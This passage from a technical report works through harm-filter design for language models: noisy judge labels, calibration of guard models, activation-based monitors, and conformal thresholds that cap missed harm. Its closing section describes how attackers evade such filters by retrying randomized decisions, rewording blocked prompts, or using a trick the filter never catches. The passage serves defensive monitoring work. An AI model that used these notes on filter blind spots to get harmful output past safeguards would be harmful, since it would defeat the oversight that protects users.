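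Cheng, Asi and Duchi's experiments mostly agree with their theory. For 108 photographs of two similar blue birds, each with 39 labels, training on all labels gave better accuracy and better probabilities than training on majority votes. On a set of 10,000 small images with about 50 labels each, the two methods differed little, because annotators agreed unanimously on more than 80% of the images. Using all labels showed an advantage when the experiment kept only the 441 images on which at most 90% of annotators agreed. Likewise, training a harm filter on all labels would probably make little difference on prompts that the target model always refuses, but a large difference on prompts that sometimes yield harm.

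Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) report in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* that, on mathematics problems, success by majority vote is easier to predict than the success rate. However, they used different statistics and different sets of problems for the two, so the results don't show which target is better for training.

### What noise-robust methods do to rare harm

A large neural network can memorise its training labels, including the wrong ones. Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) review 62 methods for limiting the effect of wrong labels in *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*. They assume that every example has one true label, but a prompt with a harm probability of 0.02 does not. The claims below about harm filters are therefore inferred from the algebra, not from experiments.

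From the labels alone, none of these methods can tell a judge's false alarm from a real harmful draw.

**Loss correction** uses the judge's hit rate s and false-positive rate f. A prompt with score u should have a recorded rate of

f + u(s − f).

During training, the builder uses log loss to compare this number with the label. The loss is lowest when u = p, so the filter learns the true probability although it is trained only on the judge's verdicts. Song and colleagues describe the same idea as an extra layer that the builder adds on top of the network for training and then removes.

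This method corrects judge mistakes and preserves rare harm, but it needs accurate values of s and f. Suppose the true f is 0.01 and s is 0.9, but the builder sets f to 0.02. Every prompt with a harm probability below about 0.011 then has a recorded rate below the assumed false-alarm rate, so the best available score for it is zero. Song and colleagues warn that error-rate estimates based only on the noisy labels tend to be poor, which is another reason to have people read a sample of answers.

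**Losses that resist outliers** limit the penalty for a label that contradicts a confident score. The simplest is absolute error, |label − u|, where u is the filter's score. For a prompt with harm probability p, its average is p + u(1 − 2p). When p is below 1/2, this is lowest at u = 0, so the filter learns to score a prompt with a harm probability of 0.40 as perfectly safe. Generalised cross-entropy falls between log loss and absolute error. At its usual setting of 0.7, it trains the filter to give scores whose log-odds are 3.3 times the true log-odds.

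The table shows the score the filter would learn from each method, given a perfect judge and unlimited data. It also includes focal loss, which engineers use for rare classes. Focal loss gives less weight to examples the filter already predicts well, and it pushes scores towards 1/2.

| Training method | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss or squared loss | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
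| Log loss on the majority of 20 draws | about 0 | about 0 | 0.13 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, setting 0.7 | 0.0000002 | 0.00005 | 0.21 |
| Focal loss, setting 2 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Generalised cross-entropy and focal loss keep prompts in order of their probability of harm, so in principle a builder can convert the scores back to probabilities. This isn't possible with absolute error, which pushes scores to 0 or 1.

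**Dropping high-loss examples** is riskier still. Suppose 10,000 prompts each have a harm probability of 0.02, one answer is drawn for each, and the filter correctly scores every prompt 0.02. About 200 answers are harmful, each with a log loss of 3.9, and the other 9,800 each have a loss of 0.02. A rule that drops the worst 2% of examples removes nearly all the harmful answers, and a filter retrained on the rest scores these prompts near zero. Song and colleagues mention a milder form of this problem, "over-cleaning", in which older methods for removing suspicious examples also discard many correct ones. It is better to use high losses to choose which flagged answers people should read, so that they can correct the judge's mistakes and leave the real harm in the data.

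**Relabelling by the model's own prediction** can erase harm from the labels if the new labels are hard, but a softer version preserves it. If the builder replaces each label with the class the filter scores as more likely, every prompt scoring below 1/2 gets a 0, even if it sometimes yields harm. The softer version replaces the label with a mixture, such as 80% of the original label and 20% of the filter's current score, u. For a prompt with harm probability p, the average target is then 0.8p + 0.2u, which equals u only when u = p. The correct score is therefore still p, though the mixture doesn't correct the judge's errors.

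**Early stopping** ends training before the network memorises individual labels. Without it, a flexible network could score a training prompt near 1 because its only draw happened to be harmful. Early stopping suits single draws because nobody has to guess which labels are wrong. The builder should stop training when the log loss on held-out draws stops falling. Accuracy would be a poor signal, because a filter can score highly on it by labelling every prompt safe. If training stops too early, the filter may miss a small group of risky prompts. Early stopping won't remove a judge's repeated mistakes, because the network can learn them like any other pattern.

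### Undoing the effects of oversampling

When few draws are harmful, engineers often repeat the harmful examples or discard some of the harmless ones. In a comparison of six ways to handle the imbalance, Mishra and colleagues used both to raise the harmful share from about 3.6% to 20%. Either change makes the filter overestimate risk.

Suppose the builder repeats each harmful draw a times and keeps a fraction b of the harmless ones. A prompt's odds of harm, p/(1 − p), then become a/b times as large. Going from a true rate of 3.6% to a training rate of 20% multiplies the odds by

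(0.20/0.80) / (0.036/0.964) = 6.7.

To recover the right score, the builder subtracts ln 6.7, or 1.90, from the log-odds of the filter's score:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(u/(1 − u)) − 1.90.

| Score after training at 20% harmful | Corrected harm probability |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.008 |
| 0.20 | 0.036 |
| 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.57 |

A threshold of 0.01 on the true scale corresponds to 0.063 on the uncorrected scale. If the builder forgets the correction and blocks scores above 0.01, the filter will block every prompt with a harm probability above about 0.0015.

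Giving harmful examples a weight w in the loss has the same effect as repeating them w times. Here, the two classes have equal total weight when w is about 27. A prompt with a harm probability of 0.01 then gets a score of 0.21.

The builder should undo the resampling before correcting for judge errors, because the judge's error rates apply to the original data. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.01, undoing the resampling turns an uncorrected score of 0.20 into a recorded rate of 0.036, and correcting for judge errors then gives a harm probability of 0.029. Reversing the order would give 0.039.

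None of this is necessary when the builder selects examples by prompt instead of by label. Taking more prompts about malware, or more with borderline scores from a preliminary filter, changes how common each kind of prompt is in the training data but not how often a given prompt yields harm. Selecting by prompt is therefore a safer way to collect more harmful examples.

### Checking scores against single draws

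Builders can check calibration without knowing p for any prompt. They draw one answer for each of a set of held-out prompts, group the prompts by score, and compare each group's mean score with its share of harmful answers. If 5,000 prompts have scores between 0.005 and 0.02, with a mean of 0.01, about 50 answers should be harmful, give or take 7. Finding 90 would show that the filter underestimates the risk. A group of only 50 prompts would usually yield zero or one harmful answer, which is too few to judge calibration.

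The groups have to be narrow around the blocking threshold. Ten equal-width groups from 0 to 1 would put scores of 0.001 and 0.09 together. Even narrow groups can hide a mixture of risky and harmless prompts, so the validation prompts have repeated draws.

Researchers often reduce the comparison to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). In the usual version for guard models, confidence is the probability assigned to the predicted class, so a score of 0.03 means 97% confidence in "safe". The ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. A useless filter can have a low ECE. If 3.6% of draws are harmful, a filter that scores every prompt zero has an ECE of only 3.6%.

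The usual fix for miscalibrated scores is temperature scaling, which divides every score's log-odds by a constant T. The builder chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data. A T above 1 makes the scores less extreme. With T = 2, for example, a score of 0.001 becomes 0.03. Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores. It also leaves a score of 0.5 where it is, so it can't by itself undo the effect of oversampling, which shifts all the log-odds in the same direction. Fitting a constant shift along with T corrects both the oversampling and how extreme the scores are.

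### How well calibrated guard models are

Existing guard models are mostly overconfident. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024). When the guards classified prompts, their average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. Several guards made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. WildGuard classified prompts with jailbreaks well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but its ECE on them was 34.9%.

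A filter can therefore rank prompts well and still give unreliable probabilities. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found the same for newer guards. Qwen3Guard was best at ranking unsafe texts, but its confidence was less reliable than that of the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), at 8.75%. LLaDA-Guard compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text.

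Temperature scaling greatly improved calibration in one study but not in another. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted one temperature for each of six general-purpose language models and cut their ECE to between a third and a sixth of its original value. When Liu, Huang and colleagues applied temperature scaling to guards, WildGuard's average ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and the ECE of another guard, MD-Judge, rose from 11.4% to 14.5% on answers. One likely reason is that Hu fitted and tested each temperature on random halves of the same collection, whereas Liu, Huang and colleagues fitted it on one small dataset and applied it to the others. A builder should fit the temperature on prompts that resemble real traffic and expect to refit it when the traffic changes.

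Liu, Huang and colleagues also tried a correction that needs no labelled data. It divides the probability a guard gives each answer by the probability it gives that answer for an empty message, to cancel any built-in bias toward one answer. This slightly improved calibration on prompts for most of the guards but raised WildGuard's ECE to 24.1%.

Average calibration can hide opposite errors on harmful and harmless texts. In Hu's test, Llama 3.1 8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, most of which it flagged as harmful. The test set was about half harmful, so scores calibrated on it would be far too high for ordinary traffic. If 3.6% of traffic is harmful and the texts are otherwise similar, a score of 0.50 on the balanced set corresponds to a 0.036 probability of harm in that traffic.

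Some guards need little recalibration. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons first. The label-only guard had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, so moving the threshold had almost no effect. When the researchers allowed it to flag only 1% of harmless items, it kept about a tenth of its recall.

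Changes to training can help too. *UniGuard* (2026) added a penalty for poor calibration, after which a confidence threshold tuned on development data transferred better to unfamiliar kinds of input. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guards to give consistent verdicts on paraphrases, which cut the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35–40%. Training for consistency suits intent labels, because a paraphrase asks for the same thing. It is less suitable for outcome labels, because Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewrites can change the harm probability by orders of magnitude.

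These studies compared scores with labels for particular texts. They don't show whether prompts that a guard scores at 0.1 yield harm in 10% of draws, so a builder has to check that on the target model.

### Prompt text or the target model's internal state

A filter can take as input either the prompt's text or the target model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes the prompt. Using activations takes little extra compute because the model produces them anyway, and they are available before the first word of the answer. But the target model has to process the prompt first, and a new version of the model requires a new filter.

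Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, compared the two approaches on 15 open models. (This Mishra is not the one who led the seven-model study.) Their main test used 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded to give a misleading impression of whether they were harmful. For example, some harmful requests came with a respectable justification, and some harmless ones contained violent words.

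They compared the classifiers with each model's refusals. A model typically refused about 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. They set every classifier's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model had refused, then counted the harmful prompts it caught. The table gives the median over the 15 models.

| What makes the decision | Harmful prompts caught |
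|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 24% |
| Sentence embeddings, small neural network | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 40% |
| Activations at the end of the request, Latent Guard | 23% |
| Activations at the end of the request, small neural network | 36% |
| Activations just before the reply, Latent Guard | 44% |

Latent Guard is an earlier method that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless examples. Here it used 200 training examples, while the small neural networks and the word-count classifier used 4,000. A neural network did about as well with activations taken at the end of the request as with sentence embeddings, which come from a general-purpose text model. The one clear advantage of these activations was in ranking harmful requests that included a persuasive justification, where a linear classifier trained on 4,000 examples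 did better than its text-based counterpart for all 15 models.

The 44% came from activations at the last token before the reply, where the model's decision to answer or refuse is easiest to read. To test this explanation, the researchers checked whether each model's score followed its own refusals on prompts where two models disagreed. Their statistic is zero if the scores reflect only the prompt. For Latent Guard, it was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. Of the 38 activation-based classifiers they tested, all those that clearly outperformed the model's refusals were strongly associated with the model's decision.

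The gain is also smaller than it looks. It was 7 percentage points for the median model, and part of it arose because the researchers detected refusals by searching for standard phrases. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were refusals in different words or partial, sanitised answers.

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar conclude that such a classifier can't serve as an independent check on the model, because it shares the model's blind spots. This objection is strong if the filter has to catch requests the model fails to recognise as harmful, but weaker if the filter estimates p(x), because p(x) depends on what the model will do.

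However, the 44% doesn't apply to such a filter, because the study labeled requests rather than outcomes. A harmful request that the model is about to refuse counts as harmful in the study, but its p(x) is close to zero. A filter trained on outcome labels would have to treat an upcoming refusal as a sign of safety and combine it with what the prompt asks for. This is an inference, since the study didn't train anything on outcomes.

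Results from Lugoloobi and colleagues indirectly support using activations to predict outcomes. They trained linear classifiers to predict how often a model would solve a mathematics problem, using 50 draws per problem for small models and 5 for a larger one. For two small models, the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.64 with activations and 0.47 with word counts. For the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with activations fell from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 0.40 at high effort. A model that reasons at length may decide what to do after the filter reads its activations, so activations could be less useful for predicting harm from reasoning models. A builder can test this on the target model by training both kinds of filter on the same outcome labels and comparing their log loss on prompts from a new source.

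## Setting the blocking threshold

The blocking threshold is the score above which a filter refuses a prompt. If the scores are calibrated, the threshold follows from how bad a harmful answer is compared with a needless refusal. Many teams can't quantify this comparison, so they cap an error rate instead. Even when the scores are poorly calibrated, they can guarantee some caps by using a set of sampled answers that have been judged for harm.

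### From costs to a threshold

Let H be the cost of a harmful answer and R the cost of refusing a prompt whose answer would have been harmless. Passing a prompt with harm probability p costs p × H on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × R. Blocking is cheaper when

p × H > (1 − p) × R, or p > R / (H + R).

The blocking threshold t is close to R/H when H, the loss from a harmful answer, is much larger than R, the loss from a needless refusal. If a harmful answer is 500 times worse than a needless refusal, t is about 0.002.

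The blocking threshold should be lower when users retry prompts. If each draw has a small probability p of being harmful, a user who tries ten times has about a 10p chance of getting at least one harmful answer. If every user tries ten times, the filter should therefore block when p is about 0.0002 or higher. Most people probably ask only once, though. If one user in twenty tries ten times and the rest try once, the average is 1.45 attempts and the threshold is about 0.0014.

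Harms also differ in severity. An operator might consider printed song lyrics five times as bad as a needless refusal, which puts the blocking threshold at a harm probability of 0.17, and help with a weapon a million times as bad. One threshold can't serve both, so the filter needs a separate probability for each kind of harm. It should multiply each probability by that harm's severity and block when the sum exceeds the expected severity of a refusal.

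### Why many teams cap an error rate

An operator may know what a lawsuit costs or how many users leave after a refusal, but how bad it is to give an answer that helps someone hurt a stranger is a moral judgment. People who can't put a number on that harm may still be able to say whether the tradeoff at a given threshold is acceptable. For example, among prompts right at a threshold of 0.002, a filter refuses an average of 499 harmless answers for every harmful one it stops.

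Error rates are easier to connect to things a team can count. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) describes a security team that screens 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing. If the screen wrongly flags 1% of legitimate emails, analysts must read about 500 extra emails a day. At 1.5%, they must read about 750. The team knows how many analysts it employs but may not know what a missed phishing email costs. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues) compares Anthropic's prompt classifiers at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because performance at low rates determines whether a classifier is usable in production.

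Capping the harm a filter lets through leads to the same kind of rule as weighting its two kinds of error. Of all filters that let through a given amount of harm, the one that refuses the fewest harmless answers blocks every prompt whose p(x) is above some threshold. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, traces this result to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer. Every cap therefore implies a relative weight for letting through a harmful answer versus refusing a harmless one. A team that sets a cap can calculate this weight and decide whether it agrees with it.

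### Error rates when prompts are only partly harmful

The usual error rates assume that each prompt is either harmful or harmless. When a prompt can be both, it makes more sense to count draws. The missed-harm share is the fraction of all harmful draws that come from prompts the filter lets through. The needless-refusal rate is the fraction of all harmless draws that come from prompts it blocks. If E is the average over prompts,

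missed-harm share = E[p(x) × passed(x)] / E[p(x)]

needless-refusal rate = E[(1 − p(x)) × blocked(x)] / E[1 − p(x)],

where passed(x) and blocked(x) are 1 or 0. A blocked prompt with a harm probability of 0.40 counts as 0.4 of a success and 0.6 of a needless refusal.

Take 10,000 prompts of three kinds, with one draw from each:

| Harm probability | Prompts | Expected harmful draws | Expected harmless draws |
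|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.02 | 900 | 18 | 882 |
| 0.0005 | 9,000 | 4.5 | 8,995.5 |

A filter that blocks only the riskiest 100 has a missed-harm share of 36% and a needless-refusal rate of 0.6%. With a threshold of 0.002, it also blocks the middle group, which lowers the missed-harm share to 7% but raises the needless-refusal rate to 9.5%.

Suppose the operator requires a missed-harm share of at most 2%. The 9,000 safest prompts are so numerous that they produce 7% of all harm, so the filter would have to block about 6,500 of them. It would make 1,999 needless refusals for each harmful answer it stopped there, four times what an operator with a ratio of 500 would accept. In this traffic, a 2% cap is therefore far stricter than the cost rule.

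Some operators would rather cap the share of harmful answers among those that are let through. Kotte proves that if the overall rate of harm is μ and the cap is α, any method must hold back at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of answers. For a cap of 0.1% in the example above, this minimum is 0.5% of answers. A prompt filter would have to block about 7.6% of prompts because it can't pick out individual harmful answers, as the minimum assumes.

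### What single draws can and can't guarantee

The builder can measure the missed-harm share without knowing p(x) for any prompt. If the builder takes one draw from each of many random prompts, each prompt yields a harmful draw with probability p(x). The fraction of harmful draws that come from passed prompts therefore directly estimates the missed-harm share.

But the same draws can't guarantee that no prompt with p(x) above t gets through, because they can't distinguish many slightly risky prompts from a few very risky ones that look the same. Suppose the threshold is 0.002 and 0.05% of the draws from passed prompts are harmful. If every passed prompt has a harm probability of 0.0005, the filter is working as intended. If one in 800 has a harm probability of 0.40 and the rest never yield harm, the filter lets through prompts 200 times riskier than the threshold, and a user who finds one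 will probably get harm within a few tries.

Repeated draws can separate the two cases, but only for the prompts the builder tests. If the builder measures p(x) precisely for 100 random passed prompts and finds none above t, then at 95% confidence, up to 3% of all passed prompts could still be above it. The builder can bound the share of passed prompts that are risky, but can't show that there are none.

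### Conformal risk control, step by step

A builder who accepts a guarantee about averages can get one without assuming anything about the quality of the scores. The method belongs to conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended it to any loss that never rises as the system gets stricter. If L₁ to Lₙ are the losses on n calibration examples, B is the largest possible loss and α is the limit, the builder chooses the least strict setting for which

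(L₁ + … + Lₙ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

For a prompt filter, a stricter setting is a lower threshold. To cap the missed-harm share, the builder goes through these steps:

1. Finish training the filter and freeze it.
2. Take one draw from each of many new prompts that represent future traffic, and have the judge label the draws.
3. Keep the n prompts whose draw was harmful and let the filter score them. The loss for each is 1 if the filter would pass it and 0 if not, so B is 1.
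4. Choose the highest threshold for which (number missed + 1) / (n + 1) is at most α.

With 499 harmful examples and a limit of 2%, the filter may miss at most 9, because the number missed plus one can be at most 10. The builder sorts the 499 scores and blocks every prompt that scores at or above the tenth lowest. At the 3.66% harm rate of Mishra and colleagues' seven-model corpus, collecting 499 harmful examples takes about 13,600 judged draws.

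The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the next harmful draw from real traffic comes from the same source as the 499, its score is equally likely to take any rank among all 500. The filter misses it only if its score is below the tenth lowest of the 499, which puts it among the ten lowest of the 500. The chance of that is 10/500, or 2%. The guarantee holds even for a useless filter, but the threshold is then so low that the filter blocks about 98% of all draws, harmful or not.

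The extra 1 in the formula counts the future draw as a miss. When the calibration set has fewer than 49 harmful examples, that miss alone exceeds a 2% limit, so the only threshold that meets the limit is one that blocks every prompt.

A builder can cap total harm in the same way by keeping all the draws and giving a loss of 1 to each harmful draw the filter passes. With about 13,600 draws and a limit of one harmful answer per 1,000 prompts, the filter can miss at most 12 harmful draws. If risky prompts became twice as common, total harm would roughly double and break the limit, even though the filter would still miss the same share of harmful answers.

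*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) sets out three conditions for methods of this kind. The losses must have an upper limit, a stricter setting must never raise a loss, and the strictest setting must always meet the target. Both caps above satisfy these conditions, and they satisfy the third because blocking everything lets no harm through.

A cap on the share of passed answers that are harmful does not meet the conditions of standard conformal risk control, because if a filter ranks prompts badly, blocking more of them can raise the harmful share of those that remain. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method can then fail by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) restores a guarantee if the calibration set is large relative to the number of candidate thresholds. Kotte instead tests thresholds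 from the strictest to the loosest and stops at the first that fails.

### On average, or with high probability

The 2% is an average over both the calibration data and the new example, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. But a builder sets the threshold from only one calibration set, and the true missed-harm share depends on which one. With 499 harmful examples and 9 missed, that share is above 2% for about 46% of possible calibration sets, and above 3.1% for 5% of them.

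An experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues shows this spread. They set a threshold for a program that outlines growths in images of the gut, so that it would miss at most 10% of the growth pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the images into 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing, the program missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. With that much variation, many individual splits must have exceeded the 10% limit.

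*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) gives a stronger guarantee. The builder computes an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold, then picks the loosest threshold where the bound is below the limit both there and at every stricter threshold. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the error rate can exceed the limit only if the builder drew a bad calibration set, which has probability at most δ.

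With δ = 0.05 and an exact binomial bound, the filter may miss only 4 of the 499 harmful examples instead of 9. To still allow 9 misses, the builder would need about 780 harmful examples, which would take about 21,300 draws. The minimum number of harmful examples rises from 49 to 149. The stricter bound seems worthwhile for a filter that will run for months on one threshold, because a bad calibration set would affect every user in that time.

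### Two tests of guaranteed thresholds

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) tested both versions in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, using a monitor that checks an answer as the model writes it. A separate model scores the text so far, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. Most of their experiments capped the false-alarm rate, the share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm. The test data were conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers, single exchanges with harm labels, and step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems.

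Both versions kept false alarms within the limit. The monitor caught nearly all unsafe outputs when it used a scorer trained to spot harm in partial answers, but when it used Llama Guard, a general guard model, it caught fewer than 80% in the multi-turn conversations. On mathematics, two other monitors that use a more complex statistical test flagged more of the wrong solutions, but much later.

In the experiment closest to a cap on missed harm, which used only the mathematics problems, the researchers capped the share of wrong solutions that got past the monitor, and the cap held. When the cap was tight, false alarms were frequent, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems. The researchers know of no other monitoring tool for language models that guarantees a missed-detection rate. Their results support the method, but they are little help in estimating how many harmless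 prompts a prompt filter would refuse at a 2% missed-harm share, because a prompt filter has less information than a monitor that reads the answer.

ConformalGuard applies the same idea to email, aiming to flag at most 1% of legitimate messages. Bista and colleagues set thresholds using 2,000 legitimate emails and tested them on 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails. The scores came from BERT, a small language model they trained for the task, and from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which they asked for a probability. The table compares the conformal threshold with one chosen in the ordinary way on a validation set.

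| Scorer | Legitimate emails flagged, ordinary | Same, conformal | Bad emails caught, ordinary | Same, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

The comparison probably makes the conformal method look better than it is. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, and a threshold that flagged at most 1% of them would almost never flag 4% of similar test emails by chance. Either the two sets differed or the ordinary method handled tied scores badly. Ties were common, since Claude gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10. Temperature scaling made no difference for these two models, because it can't separate emails that have the same score.

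Coarse scores are an even bigger problem at the thresholds a harm filter needs. Claude's lowest score above zero was 0.05 and GPT-4o's was 0.1, so a builder using these scores can't set a threshold of 0.002. The closest options are to block every prompt that scores above zero or to pass some that the model rates at 5% or more.

### When the judge's labels are wrong

Like the high-probability method, Neyman–Pearson classification aims to keep the more serious of two error rates below a limit with high probability while making the other as small as possible. The standard algorithm trains a scorer on part of the data, sorts the scores of held-out examples from the more serious class, and sets the threshold by counting from one end of the sorted scores. For 499 harmful examples, a 2% limit and 95% confidence, both methods allow 4 misses.

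In *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021) found that when some labels are wrong, the plain algorithm still keeps the rate of serious errors below the limit, but much further below it than necessary. In their example, a single measurement follows a bell curve centred on 0 for the serious class and on 2 for the other, and 15% of the examples labelled as serious really belong to the other class. With unlimited data and a limit of 5%, the algorithm sets the cut at 2.52, where the true rate of serious errors is only 0.6%. That cut misclassifies 70% of the other class, compared with 36% if the algorithm had correct labels.

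The judge's false alarms can affect a harm filter far more. Suppose 3.66% of draws are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful draws and 1% of harmless ones. About 23% of the flagged draws are then false alarms. If the filter may pass only 2% of all flagged draws, then even if they are all false alarms, it passes at most 9% of the false alarms. If the prompts behind the false alarms look like ordinary harmless prompts, the filter will refuse more than 90% of harmless traffic. The real effect is probably smaller, because judges tend to raise false alarms on sensitive topics, which the filter also scores highly.

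Yao and colleagues correct for this with two numbers: a, the share of flagged draws that are truly harmful, and b, the share of unflagged draws that are. Translated to a filter, their result is that the recorded missed share exceeds the true one by

(1 − a) / (a − b) × (pass rate of unflagged draws − pass rate of flagged draws).

In the example, a is 0.774 and b is 0.004. A filter that passes 90% of unflagged draws and 22% of flagged ones seems to miss far too much harm, but it actually misses only about 2%.

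Yao and colleagues' method needs values of a and b that understate the amount of error. They found that even estimates that are right on average break the guarantee, because they often overstate the error and loosen the threshold too much. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026) point out in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* that if the values are far too low, the method does little better than ignoring the errors.

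Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the error rates from the noisy labels. The labels alone don't determine these rates, but they do under the added assumption that the log-odds of the true label are a weighted sum of known features. In simulations and on real data, their classifiers did nearly as well as they would have with known error rates. The log-odds assumption suits a harm filter fairly well, since it allows a prompt to be harmful only some of the time.

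Both methods also assume that the judge has one error rate for all harmful draws and one for all harmless draws. Real judges' error rates vary within each group, which can make the result too loose instead of too strict. If the judge misses subtle harm and the filter gives the same prompts low scores, those cases never enter the calibration set, and the true share of missed harm is higher than the guarantee implies. With enough staff, it is simpler to have people read the roughly 580 flagged answers among the 13,600 draws and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

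### Ambiguous labels and random scores

Conformal methods need a rule for examples with conflicting labels. Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, studied photographs of skin conditions on which dermatologists often disagreed. Their system outputs a set of possible diagnoses that should contain the right one at a chosen rate. They calibrated it for 72% on majority-vote labels, but it fell short by 10 percentage points on average when they measured it against the range of expert opinion. They solve this by picking a label at random for each photograph, with probability proportional to the experts' support for it.

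For a harm filter, a single draw is already a random label of this kind, so the ordinary guarantee applies without adjustment. Majority votes would cause the same problem as in the skin study, because prompts that yield harm in 15% of draws would no longer count as harmful calibration examples.

With several labels per photograph, Stutz and colleagues' simpler method guarantees only that the error rate is at most double the limit, though in tests it stayed close to the limit itself. A second version comes very close to the original guarantee, but it has to set aside part of the calibration data for an extra step. Conformal risk control needs no such split if the builder combines all the draws from a prompt into one loss. Give each prompt a weight equal to the fraction of its draws that were harmful. The condition for a 2% limit becomes

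total weight missed + 1 ≤ 0.02 × (total weight + 1).

With one draw per prompt, this is the same rule as before. Under this rule, extra draws from the same prompt are a poor use of a calibration budget. If the builder splits the 13,600 draws across 1,360 prompts, ten each, the total weight is about 50, and the filter is allowed to miss almost nothing.

*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) develops two variants that handle random model outputs by averaging losses within batches. The variant that uses random weights gave thresholds that varied less between calibrations. In both variants, the extra 1 in the formula is divided by the number of batches rather than the number of examples. With 100 batches, this term takes up about half of a 2% limit, so these variants suit looser limits better.

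Another approach is to predict a range for p(x) itself. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) builds on a method that predicts a region for the whole distribution of labels, which for a filter would be a range for p(x). The filter could then block any prompt whose range extends above t. The builder would need calibration prompts with many draws each. Even then, a 90% guarantee would mean that the range contains p(x) for 90% of prompts on average, so it could still be wrong for most of the risky ones.

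The filter's scores can be random too, for example when a language model produces them by sampling. Bista and colleagues sampled GPT-4o's scores and found that averaging three runs per email raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105. With the conformal threshold, the filter then caught 73.2% of bad emails, up from 28.5%, and flagged about 0.5% of legitimate emails in both cases. The conformal guarantee holds as long as the builder fixes the averaging procedure before calibration.

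Breaking ties at random let GPT-4o catch 80% of bad emails but made 17% of decisions depend on a random number. In a prompt filter, this would encourage users to retry blocked prompts. If the filter blocks a prompt in 90% of runs, a user who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once. The operator can avoid this by storing the first decision for each prompt and reusing it.

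### Changing traffic and deliberate attacks

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the calibration examples and the future one does not depend on their order. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable. Prompts collected in spring may not be exchangeable with those that arrive in autumn, and a new version of the target model changes which draws are harmful.

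Even a mild shift in the data can make a calibrated threshold miss its target. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT to flag at most 1% of legitimate emails in one collection, it flagged 2.1% of those in another. Kotte moved thresholds between datasets for models that extract names, answer questions and classify text. In 14 of 16 transfers to a dataset where the model's overall error rate was above the target, the threshold failed to meet the target.

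If the builder knows how the mix of prompts has changed, Angelopoulos and colleagues' weighted version can restore the guarantee. For example, if malware questions become three times as common relative to other prompts, each malware example in the calibration set gets three times the weight. The weighting does not correct for changes in how often a given prompt yields harm.

Attackers cause a different kind of shift, because they look for prompts that the filter passes. Suppose the filter's missed-harm share is 2%, and then a new trick that it never catches grows to account for a tenth of all harmful draws. The missed-harm share rises to 0.9 × 2% + 10%, or 11.8%. No calibration set from before the trick could have revealed this. The filter also changes the traffic, because people reword blocked prompts, and the versions that get through are the ones that score below the threshold.

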